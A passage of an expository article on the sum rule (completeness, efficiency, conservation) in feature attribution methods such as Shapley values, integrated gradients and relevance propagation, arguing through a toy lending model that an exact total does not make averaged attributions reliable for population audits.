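# Completeness and conservation axioms in feature attribution, and whether they support population-level audits

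## Attribution scores, sum rules and audits of a population

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a machine learning model, such as a credit score or a diagnosis. An attribution method gives each of the model's inputs a number for its part in that output. In several of the best-known methods, the numbers add up exactly to a fixed total.

Much of the work on feature attribution set out to explain single decisions. Researchers, and lately some financial supervisors, also want to know how a model treats a whole population, and one approach is to average the attribution scores over many people. These averages may not explain the population's results, even though each person's scores add up to an exact total, because the exact total guarantees less than the word "completeness" suggests.

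### Models, features and references

A model can be treated as a function: several numbers go in and one comes out. The numbers that go in are the features and the number that comes out is the output. Take a toy lender that scores applicants on two features, income (I) and postcode (P), each of which is either 0 or 1. Its model f produces these scores:

| | P = 0 | P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| I = 0 | 10 | 20 |
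| I = 1 | 30 | 60 |

High income is worth 20 extra points in postcode 0 and 40 in postcode 1, so the features interact, and income has no fixed price in points. The lender has eight applicants in two groups:

| Group | Applicants (I, P) | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,1), (1,1), (1,0), (0,0) | 60, 60, 30, 10 | 40 |
| B | (1,0), (0,1), (0,0), (0,0) | 30, 20, 10, 10 | 17.5 |

Group membership is not a feature. The model never receives it.

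An attribution for one applicant is a list of numbers, one per feature, showing how much each feature contributed to her score compared with a reference. The reference (many authors write "baseline" or "background") is an input, or set of inputs, that represents the absence of the features. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue for a reference by analogy with blame, since people who blame a cause have in mind how things would have gone without it. For an image classifier, the usual reference is a black image.

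In the lender example, (0,0) is an adequate reference. An applicant with (1,1) scores 60, which is 50 points above the reference, and one possible attribution assigns 30 of those points to income and 20 to postcode. The amount to explain changes with the reference. The same applicant is only 30 points above (1,0), and 31.25 points above the average of all eight applicants, which is 28.75. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that requiring attributions to sum to an exact total without a reference leads to a contradiction.

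### What an auditor of a population asks

Explaining one person's result and auditing a system across a population involve different questions. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) illustrates this with a predictive policing system. A person visited by the police may ask which facts about him led the system to flag him. An oversight agency may ask how much race or gender influences the system's decisions over the entire population, or whether those decisions differ systematically between groups.

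An auditor of the lender's model might begin by asking which feature drives scores overall. She will also want to explain the 22.5-point gap between the average scores of groups A and B, usually called the demographic parity gap. For a model that outputs yes or no, this gap is the difference between the proportions of yeses in the two groups.

Auditors may also need to know whether a model uses a feature that it must not use, and correlation makes this harder to determine. Datta and colleagues imagine a moving company whose hiring system receives both gender and weight-lifting ability. Men lift more on average, and the system approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, and the number of women approved does not change. When she does the same with lifting ability, women's hiring rises by 20%. Lifting ability therefore drives the result and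 gender does not, although gender and hiring correlate strongly. The distinction matters legally in the United States, where an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

A model can also produce a gap without access to a protected characteristic if a permitted feature is a proxy, meaning that it is correlated with the characteristic. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, cites the 2019 Apple Card case, in which women appeared to get lower credit limits than similar men although gender was not an explicit input. Postcode could be a proxy at the toy lender, since half of group A has P = 1 and only a quarter of group B does.

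The moving-company analyst got her answer by changing an input for everybody in the group and looking at the group's hiring rate. She did not score individuals or average anything that had to satisfy a sum rule. Datta and colleagues apply the same procedure directly to the gap between two groups. Averaging individual attributions is a different way to answer the same questions, and it needs its own justification.

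### The sum rule and its names

That justification usually starts from the exact total. Write x for the case, x′ for the reference, and φᵢ for the score of feature i out of n. Then the rule is

$$\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 + \dots + \varphi_n = f(x) - f(x')$$

For the applicant with (1,1), the attributions sum to 30 + 20 = 50, which equals f(x) − f(x′) = 60 − 10. If the reference is a set of inputs, the average output over the set replaces f(x′), as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows for a method that attributes over a whole dataset. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the formula "the closest the field has to a universal target".

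"Sum rule" is a convenient general name for it, because each tradition has its own:

| Name | Where it belongs | What the shares or scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance | cost sharing, in economics | the whole cost |
| Efficiency | Shapley values, in cooperative game theory | what all the players earn together |
| Completeness | integrated gradients | f(x) − f(x′) |
| Local accuracy | SHAP, which applies Shapley values to models | f(x) minus the average output |
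| Summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT, for neural networks | f(x) − f(x′) |
| Conservation | layer-wise relevance propagation, for neural networks | f(x) |

The methods average over orders in which features arrive, integrate slopes along a line, or pass the output back through a network, but their totals are closely related. Conservation differs from the other sum rules in having no visible reference. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remove most of this difference in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, by noting that relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation fixed at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose method uses an explicit reference, recommend one whose output is near zero, so that the scores sum to roughly the output itself.

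The rule is older than machine learning. Lloyd Shapley included it in his 1953 solution for dividing a coalition's winnings among its players. Economists who study how to split the cost of a joint project also require it, under the name "budget balance", because the shares must cover the full cost. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) applied cost-sharing methods to explaining why a quantity changed, and called budget balance "completeness".

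One of their examples shows why anyone would insist on the rule. A firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the unit price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. An obvious shortcut multiplies each variable's change by the slope of spending at the final values. This gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate, a total of 130.5. A manager who used these figures to divide blame between the manufacturing and procurement departments would assign them about 50% more than the actual rise.

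The word "completeness" has at least two other meanings in this literature. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for how well an attribution reveals all the features that the model's prediction depends on. The paper treats this as one side of faithfulness, the agreement between an attribution and what the model does when its inputs change. An attribution can satisfy the sum rule but do badly on this measure, for example by giving income all 50 of the applicant's points and hiding the postcode's contribution.

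Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use "complete" in yet another sense, for a ranking that orders every feature without ties. They prove that when features correlate strongly, no ranking can be at once complete, faithful to the model, and stable when the developer retrains the model from a different random seed. The sum rule is not one of these conditions, so a reader who takes "complete" to mean "adds up" will misread the result.

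### The argument for auditing by attribution

Sundararajan and colleagues ask rather little of the sum rule. They describe it as a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting", and as clearly desirable where people use the model's score as a number, for instance to set insurance premiums from credit features. An audit of a population needs more than a sanity check. Set out in full, the argument for one runs like this:

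1. The scores for each case account for the whole of that case's output.
2. Averages of the scores therefore account for the population's outputs.
3. A feature's average therefore shows how far the model's behaviour depends on that feature.
4. An auditor can therefore rely on it.

Premise 1 has strong backing, and some authors treat the sum rule as more than a sanity check. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) requires an exact sum for an explanation method to count as valid, and confirms on 100 images that its own scores meet this condition at three depths of the network. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give a better reason for the rule in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, which is that it gives meaning to a score's size and sign. Under the rule, "income, 30" means 30 points on the lender's own scale,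 whereas a bare importance rating of 30 would have no unit.

Premise 2 follows from arithmetic, at least for a plain average against a fixed reference. The model's outputs for the eight applicants average 28.75, which is 18.75 above its output at the reference (0,0). Each applicant's scores sum to the difference between that applicant's output and the reference output, so the average income score and the average postcode score must sum to 18.75, whichever method produced them.

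There is also a positive reason to start from individual cases. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search pages and on ordinary websites:

| | Search: cost per click | Search: clicks | Websites: cost per click | Websites: clicks | Overall cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 | 100 | $0.01 | 100 | $0.505 |
| After | $2 | 100 | $0.02 | 10,000 | $0.0396 |

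The cost per click has doubled for both kinds of advertising, but the overall cost per click has fallen sharply because nearly all the clicks now come from the cheaper kind. Spending has risen by $299. An analyst who works from the overall figures will conclude that the cost per click reduced spending, by about $2,397 under the method that Sun and Sundararajan recommend. If she instead divides the change separately for each kind of advertising and adds the results, she will find that the cost per click increased spending by $150.50. The second answer is the sensible one, which is a reason to calculate attributions for each group and then add them, rather than calculate them from the overall figures. But both answers satisfy the sum rule, since the shares for price and clicks add up to exactly $299 in each, even though the two answers differ on whether price raised or lowered spending.

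The best source for premise 3 is *Explainable AI for Trees*, by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019). They combine many individual explanations to describe a whole model, and hold that the result remains faithful to the model because each explanation is. For a mortality risk model with 79 features and data on 14,407 people, they rank the features in a bar chart by average absolute SHAP score.

Their more persuasive evidence comes from a simulated deployment of a hospital model that predicts how long procedures will take. There the scores divide up the model's error instead of its output. The researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the scores for the room 6 feature showed clearly where it began. The same kind of plot revealed a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary problem in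 the configuration of the electronic records. An overseer can therefore learn something true and useful about a model by following scores over many cases. But premise 3 is about measuring dependence, which is harder than finding a fault that somebody can then confirm by other means.

A defender of premise 3 can also cite Lundberg and Lee, who prove that if a method obeys the sum rule, gives missing features a score of zero, and never lowers a feature's score when its contribution grows, its scores must be the Shapley values. On this view, the analyst does not choose how to split the score between income and postcode. But the proof assumes a rule for what the model outputs when only some features are known (the value function), and Sarpong and Commey regard that rule as often the most consequential choice in the procedure.

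The sum rule alone does not support premise 3 in this way. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and called its sum rule a conservation law. They warned in the same paper that a division satisfying the law need not be unique or provide a meaningful interpretation of the prediction.

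On premise 4, supervisors are already moving towards such tools. *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), a Bank of England working paper, estimates Shapley values for the inputs of a model that predicts mortgage defaults. In *Project Noor*, the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub is working with authorities in Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia to build a prototype that supervisors could use to check the transparency, fairness and robustness of banks' models. This work is evidence of demand, but it does not show that the averages are reliable.

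Caraker and colleagues conclude that attribution scores are not reliable, at least for audits that look for proxies among correlated features. In their credit example, income and the ratio of debt to income correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.85, and across 20 retrainings on the same data each can rank as the top driver about half the time. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to certify how a lender builds its models. An auditor of a single deployed model doesn't need to resolve it, since Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, but she still needs premise 3.

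## How Shapley values, integrated gradients and relevance propagation reach an exact sum

The auditor's argument assumes that each person's scores add up to the model's full output for that person. In theory, Shapley values, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all have this property, and the proofs are short. None of the proofs depends on how well the method splits the total between features, so a correct total is weak evidence about any single score.

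### Shapley values

A model can be treated as a cooperative game in which the features are the players and the value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S take the applicant's values. For the lender, any feature outside S can keep its value from the reference (0,0). Then v is 10 when neither feature takes the applicant's value, 30 when only income does, 20 when only postcode does, and 60 when both do. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) call this Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

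Now switch the features from the reference to the applicant's values one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in output at its switch. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over every order:

| Order | Output at each stage | Income | Postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 10, 30, 60 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Postcode, then income | 10, 20, 60 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
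| Average | | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Every order distributes exactly 50 points because the changes telescope. Write v₀ for the output before any switch, v₁ for the output after one switch, and so on up to vₙ. The credits along one order add up to

$$(v_1 - v_0) + (v_2 - v_1) + \dots + (v_n - v_{n-1}) = v_n - v_0 = f(x) - f(x')$$

When the contributions from one feature order are added up, each intermediate output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave the final output minus the starting output. This total is the same for every order, so the Shapley values, which average the contributions over all orders, also add up to it.

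With N for the set of all n features, the usual formula groups the orders by which features come before feature i:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of feature orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. A mathematics thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), proves the sum from this formula by collecting terms. Each intermediate v(S) has a plus sign in the scores of features inside S and a minus sign in the scores of those outside it, and the weights cancel.

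The proof uses only the first and last outputs, so errors in the intermediate outputs, however large, don't change the total. Suppose a bug in the auditor's code returned 500 instead of 30 for income alone. Income's contribution would then be 490 in one order and 40 in the other, and postcode's would be −440 and 10. The averages are 265 and −215, which still add up to 50.

The sum doesn't depend on weighting the orders equally either. An analyst who gave the income-first order nine times the weight of the other would get 22 and 28, which still add up to 50. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a family of such methods, one for each way of assigning probabilities to the orders.

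The exact sum requires an average over the orders in which features are added, and some reasonable-looking averages don't meet this requirement. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) compares the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every set S that feature i could join. The two values are equal when a model has two features, but they can differ when it has three. If a model adds 12 points only when all three features are switched on, each feature's Shapley value is 4, for a total of 12, while each Banzhaf value is 3, for a total of 9. The two methods often rank features similarly in practice, so this shortfall matters little to an analyst who wants only a ranking.

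### Integrated gradients

A neural network usually has a slope with respect to each input, so an analyst could score the inputs with the same slope-based shortcut that overcharged the firm's departments for foreign goods. But the slope may be zero at an input's current value even though that input produced the entire change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the shortcut assigns x a score of zero even though x raised the output by 1.

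Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting slopes along the whole straight line from the reference x′ to the input x:

$$\varphi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point at which the method takes the slopes moves from the reference to the input.

The lender's table has only four points and therefore no slopes, but the polynomial f(I,P) = 10 + 20I + 10P + 20IP passes through all four. Its slope with respect to income is 20 + 20P, and with respect to postcode 10 + 20I. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1) both features equal α, so

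$$\varphi_I = \int_0^1 (20 + 20\alpha)\,d\alpha = 30, \qquad \varphi_P = \int_0^1 (10 + 20\alpha)\,d\alpha = 20$$

The scores again sum to 50. For the general proof, apply the chain rule to the output as the point moves:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr) = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. This is the gradient theorem, which extends the fundamental theorem of calculus to paths. The theorem requires f to be differentiable almost everywhere, in a technical sense that common neural networks satisfy. Tree ensembles have no useful gradients, as Sundararajan and Najmi note, so integrated gradients does not apply to them.

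The theorem holds for any reasonably smooth path between the two points, so the straight line is a choice. Raising income fully and then postcode attributes 20 to income and 30 to postcode, while the opposite order gives 40 and 10, matching the two Shapley orders in the table above. Shapley values average over paths along the edges of the box between reference and input, while integrated gradients follows the straight line through its interior.

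Both methods arrive at 30 and 20 partly by luck. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, write integrated gradients as a power series, in which a product of two features splits evenly between them. Income therefore gets its own 20 points plus half of the 20 from the term 20IP, and the Shapley value splits that term the same way. Replacing 20IP with 20IP² fits the lender's four scores just as well, but integrated gradients then gives 26.67 and 23.33, because it assigns postcode two thirds of the interaction. The Shapley values stay at 30 and 20.

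Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs move from (0,0) to (1,3), the output rises by 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to the first number, while the Shapley value attributes half to each. The researchers call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

### What a step count does to the sum

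A computer cannot evaluate infinitely many slopes, so it takes m points along the line and adds up the slopes there. If it takes the slope at the end of each of m equal steps, the lender's scores come out like this:

| Steps | Income | Postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 55 |
| 20 | 30.5 | 20.5 | 51 |
| 200 | 30.05 | 20.05 | 50.1 |

With one step, the method uses only the slopes at the final values, so it reduces to the slope shortcut. With more steps, the excess shrinks as 20/m, where m is the number of steps.

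Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps usually brought the integral within 5%, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) shows where the error comes from. Its approximate bound multiplies the squared length of each step by how fast the slope is changing there, adds up the products and halves the total. With m equal steps, the bound for the lender is 20/m, exactly the error in the table. The paper's algorithm then places the points to minimize the bound.

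The number of integration steps required varies in recent work. In a graph-based weather model, *GNN-VIEW* (2026) recovers 99.42% of one shift in predicted temperature with four steps, but recommends eight because the gap at four steps varies between cases. For a language model, *XU-RS* (2026) compares a prompt with 128 references, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. The final estimate alone takes 73,216 gradient evaluations. A method that follows a curved path can introduce further error because it may also have to estimate the path's direction numerically. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports both this error and the error from using a finite number of steps.

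Failing the check is stronger evidence of numerical error than passing it is of accuracy. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the sum equals the numerical error of the integral, and uses this to justify the gap as a measure of approximation quality. But this is the integral for the total, in which errors in individual scores can cancel.

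For f(x,y) = x² − y² and a path from (0,0) to (1,1), the correct scores are 1 and −1. A single step gives 2 and −2, which are twice as large but still sum to the correct total, 0.

A better check is to recompute the scores with more steps and compare them one by one. *GNN-VIEW* does a version of this by correlating the attributions at m steps with those at 2m. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which attributes an output to paths through a network instead of input features, uses the scores at 512 steps as its reference. On 1,012 images, the gap in the total was below 1% of the output difference even at the smallest step count. At 64 steps, the errors in individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution. The sum check would therefore have been a reliable guide in that network, but confirming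 this required comparing the individual scores.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance propagation works backwards through a network and needs access to its internal values. Each unit j in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the result. Write zᵢⱼ for the product that input i contributes, and zⱼ for the total including the bias. The method starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to f(x). Every unit then passes its relevance Rⱼ back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, and each input adds up what it receives:

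$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Suppose first that all biases are zero. Then the fractions for each unit j add up to 1, and conservation from one layer to the next follows from changing the order in which one adds:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_j \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_j R_j$$

Repeating this layer by layer carries the total f(x) from the output down to the features. Unlike integrated gradients, the method doesn't use slopes, and it works even where a unit's function has jumps, as Bach and colleagues point out.

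The proof requires the fractions to add up to 1 but doesn't limit the size of each one. If a unit has two inputs that contribute 101 and −100, its output is 1. If its relevance is also 1, the inputs receive relevance scores of 101 and −100. These scores conserve relevance, but each is about a hundred times as large in magnitude as the relevance being distributed. The scores can grow without bound as the contributions come closer to canceling.

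Bach and colleagues offer two ways to tame them. One adds a stabiliser ε to the size of the denominator. The other divides positive and negative contributions separately, giving the positive ones a total weight α and the negative ones β, where α + β = 1. On the same unit they produce very different scores:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain proportions | 101 | −100 | 1 |
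| Stabiliser, ε = 1 | 50.5 | −50 | 0.5 |
| Separate division, α = β = ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Separate division, α = 2, β = −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The stabiliser absorbs half of the relevance here, and a very large one would absorb all of it. Dividing the positive and negative contributions separately preserves the total, but with equal weights it gives a positive score to an input that lowered the output by 100.

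Biases also break the sum, because a bias takes a share of the relevance, and that share is not assigned to any feature. A small network can reproduce the lender's four scores. Its hidden layer passes on I and P unchanged and computes h = max(0, I + P − 1). The output unit then computes 20I + 10P + 20h plus a bias of 10. For the applicant with (1,1), h is 1 and the output is 60.

In the backward pass, income receives 20 points of relevance, postcode 10 and the unit h 20, and the output's bias absorbs the remaining 10. Income and postcode each contribute 1 to h, and h's bias of −1 brings its total to 1. Because each contribution equals that total, each input receives all 20 of h's points. Income ends up with 40 and postcode with 30. These add up to 70 rather than the output of 60, because the output's bias removed 10 points and h's bias added 20.

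Bach and colleagues allow the analyst to redistribute a bias's share among the unit's inputs. Doing so equally gives income 35 and postcode 25, which restores the total of 60. (It is 60 and not 50 because conservation targets the output itself.)

Checking the relevance sum catches failures that other tests miss. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) found that in several recent image networks, relevance falls to zero or grows several-fold while the heatmap still highlights the right object.

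### A sum that holds by construction

Checking the sum can be useless when Shapley values are estimated. An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, or more than a million sets for 20 features, so analysts estimate the values instead, often with KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method that Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP.

KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. It looks for scores that predict v(S) by simple addition, so that the predicted output for a set is v(∅), the output with no features switched on, plus the scores of the features in the set. It chooses the scores that minimise

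$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\varphi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With this choice of weights π, a fit to all the sets returns exactly the Shapley values. The weight becomes infinite for the empty set and for the full set, which forces the fit to match the model at both ends. In practice the software imposes the sum rule as a constraint:

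$$\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) makes explicit that satisfying the constraint takes only two evaluations of v, on the empty and full feature sets, whereas an exact fit needs all 2ⁿ. KernelSHAP evaluates a random sample of the sets in between, and the constraint holds however good or bad that sample is.

The lender's model has only two sets in between, so the possible fits are easy to list:

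| Sets sampled | Income | Postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Postcode alone | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The first fit puts the features in the wrong order, and checking the sum cannot reveal this. Van Batenburg's proof of the regression result shows why. It solves for all the scores but one and sets the last to the remainder of the total, so any error in the others reappears in the last score with the opposite sign.

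Other estimators also satisfy the sum by construction. *Adalina* (2026) describes one that starts with an equal split of the total and then adds a correction for each sampled set. The corrections for each set sum to zero across the features. Before drawing any samples, this estimator would give income and postcode 25 points each, which already satisfies the sum. *RelShap* (2026) explains that Leverage SHAP, a newer variant of KernelSHAP with a different sampling scheme, also satisfies the sum by construction.

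The sum rule fixes the average score but not how scores differ between features, so only each feature's score minus that average remains to be estimated. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) analyses KernelSHAP's accuracy on these centred scores.

The size of the error depends on the model and the sample. If the value function is purely additive, a few suitable sets recover the scores exactly (*Shapley Values*, 2025), so the difficulty comes from interactions. Covert and Lee ran the estimator 250 times for one prediction from census income data and found that nearly all of its error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias. The variance of their unbiased version is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples. They also found that the estimator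 converges faster when each sampled set is paired with its complement, the set of all the other features.

An auditor can demand better evidence than a correct total. Covert and Lee provide uncertainty estimates and a rule for deciding when the scores have converged, and an auditor can ask for both. Developers can also compare estimates with the true values on problems small or simple enough to solve exactly. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) makes this comparison with 10 to 640 evaluations per feature, and finds that with enough samples a tree-based estimator can have an error several orders of magnitude lower than Leverage SHAP's.

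### The other axioms and what they determine

Many divisions satisfy the sum rule, so the argument for Shapley values uses three further axioms. Symmetry requires two features to have equal scores if adding either one to any set of the other features changes v by the same amount. The null player (or dummy) axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes v. Linearity requires that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

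Shapley's theorem states that only one method satisfies the null player, symmetry and linearity axioms together with efficiency, which is game theory's name for the sum rule. The lender's model illustrates the proof. Its outputs above the reference break down into a bonus of 20 for high income, a bonus of 10 for postcode 1, and a further 20 for having both. Postcode is a null player in the first bonus, so efficiency gives all 20 points to income. By the same reasoning, postcode gets all 10 points of the second. The two features are symmetric in the joint bonus, so each receives 10. By linearity, these amounts add up to 30 for income and 20 for postcode. Any value function breaks down into bonuses like these, one for each set of features, so the axioms determine every attribution.

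All four axioms are needed to single out Shapley values. Without symmetry, an analyst could use a single fixed order and report 20 and 30. Without the null player axiom, she could split every total equally, and without efficiency, she could use Banzhaf values.

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem for SHAP follows a later result by the economist H. Peyton Young, which replaces Shapley's linearity and null player axioms with the condition that a player's score never falls when its contribution grows. Lundberg and Lee call this condition consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) shows that the Saabas method, an earlier way to score features in decision trees, keeps the exact sum but violates consistency.

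Lundberg and Lee also wrongly held that consistency makes symmetry redundant. Van Batenburg's counterexample removes features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output. On the lender's model, removing income first credits income with 60 − 20 = 40 points and postcode with 20 − 10 = 10. The sum is exact because the drops telescope, missing features score zero, and consistency holds because each score is a single contribution, but these scores are not the Shapley values. The theorem is correct if symmetry is added back as an axiom and both symmetry and consistency are restricted to the features present in the input.

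Integrated gradients has a similar theorem. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a cost-sharing result that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs receive identical scores. Among single paths, only the straight line also treats symmetric features equally. If averaging over several paths is allowed, Shapley values also meet all of these conditions. Relevance propagation fails implementation invariance, so its scores can depend on how a network is built as well as on the function it computes.

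Sundararajan and Najmi object that analysts who choose different value functions get different Shapley scores, and that the uniqueness theorems apply equally to each set.

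## How the sum leaves the division among features open

For one applicant, the sum rule is a single equation with as many unknowns as the model has features. With n features, n − 1 of the scores can take any values, and the rule then fixes the last one. The scores for the lender's applicant with (1,1) must add up to 50, so 30 and 20 satisfy the rule, as do 1,000 and −950.

More applicants don't help, because each one brings one new equation and n new unknowns. The lender's eight applicants supply eight equations for sixteen scores, and the averages are as free as the scores behind them:

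| Rule | Applicant (1,1): income, postcode | Average of all eight: income, postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30, 20 | 12.5, 6.25 |
| Equal division | 25, 25 | 9.375, 9.375 |
| Everything to income | 50, 0 | 18.75, 0 |
| Everything to postcode | 0, 50 | 0, 18.75 |

Every row adds up to 50 for the applicant and 18.75 for the average. An auditor who asks which feature drives the lender's scores could conclude that it is income, postcode or neither, depending on the row.

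Of these rules, only the Shapley value depends on how the model treats the two features. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ESENSC* that equal division needs only the output with no features switched on and the output with all of them. If the lender moved to a model that ignores postcode and returns 10 + 50I, the applicant with (1,1) would still score 60, and equal division would still credit her postcode with 25 points.

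An analyst can also make almost any set of scores add up to the required total. Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues note in *Soft Local Completeness* that multiplying every score by the same factor is enough. If the total must be 50, raw scores of 1 and 4 become 10 and 40. This works even on a flat map, which gives every pixel of an image the same score and so explains nothing.

Rules that do use the model's outputs can still produce absurd divisions. In an example from Hiraki and colleagues, one feature alone raises the output by 10, another alone lowers it by 9, and together they raise it by 15. The solo effects add up to only 1, so a rule that divides the 15 points in proportion to them must multiply each by 15. It returns 150 and −135, whereas the Shapley values are 17 and −2. If the solo effects are −3 and 2 and the joint effect is 1, the same rule returns 3 and −2, and both signs are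 wrong.

### Whether the other axioms settle the division

Defenders of Shapley values and integrated gradients combine the sum rule with other axioms, which exclude some divisions but still allow more than one. The null player axiom excludes equal division and both of the all-to-one rules. But both methods satisfy efficiency, null player, linearity and symmetry, and they still divide the sum differently.

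Take f = I × P², the form of interaction that they divided differently at the toy lender, with both features moving from 0 to 1. Neither feature changes the output on its own, so the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Integrated gradients gives

$$\varphi_I = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \varphi_P = \int_0^1 2\alpha \cdot \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Both pairs add up to 1. Symmetry can't be used to choose between them because the two methods apply it to different objects. Shapley's axiom applies to the value function, which contains the model's outputs at only four points, and income and postcode are interchangeable there. The version for integrated gradients applies to the model itself, where the two features are not interchangeable because only postcode is squared.

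Sundararajan and Najmi show how to get from one method to the other. Cut each feature's move into m equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and add up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. For I × P², income's score works out at (2m + 1)/(6m):

| Steps per feature | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
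| 100 | 0.335 | 0.665 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms. Once features can vary continuously, infinitely many methods do, so a uniqueness theorem needs something more.

Sundararajan and Najmi derive each method from one extra axiom and a requirement that units of measurement make no difference. The Shapley value follows from demand monotonicity, which requires, for example, that if a model never penalises extra income, an applicant's income score must not fall when her income rises. Integrated gradients follows from proportionality, which requires that if a model uses only the total of its features and the reference is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values.

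For example, (x₁ + x₂)³ rises by 216 from (0,0) to (5,1). Integrated gradients divides this increase into 180 and 36, while the Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46. If the features are debts to two banks, the 5:1 division from integrated gradients looks right, since a pound owed to one bank counts the same as a pound owed to the other. But demand monotonicity is also a sensible requirement, and the sum rule gives no reason to prefer either axiom.

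The choice can change the explanation that a refused applicant receives. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, apply the stepwise method to German credit data. For one applicant, changing four features would raise the model's score by 0.6569 and secure approval. They compare the Shapley value, a version with five steps per feature, and "equal surplus", which gives each feature its solo effect and shares the remainder equally:

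| Feature | Shapley value | Five steps | Equal surplus |
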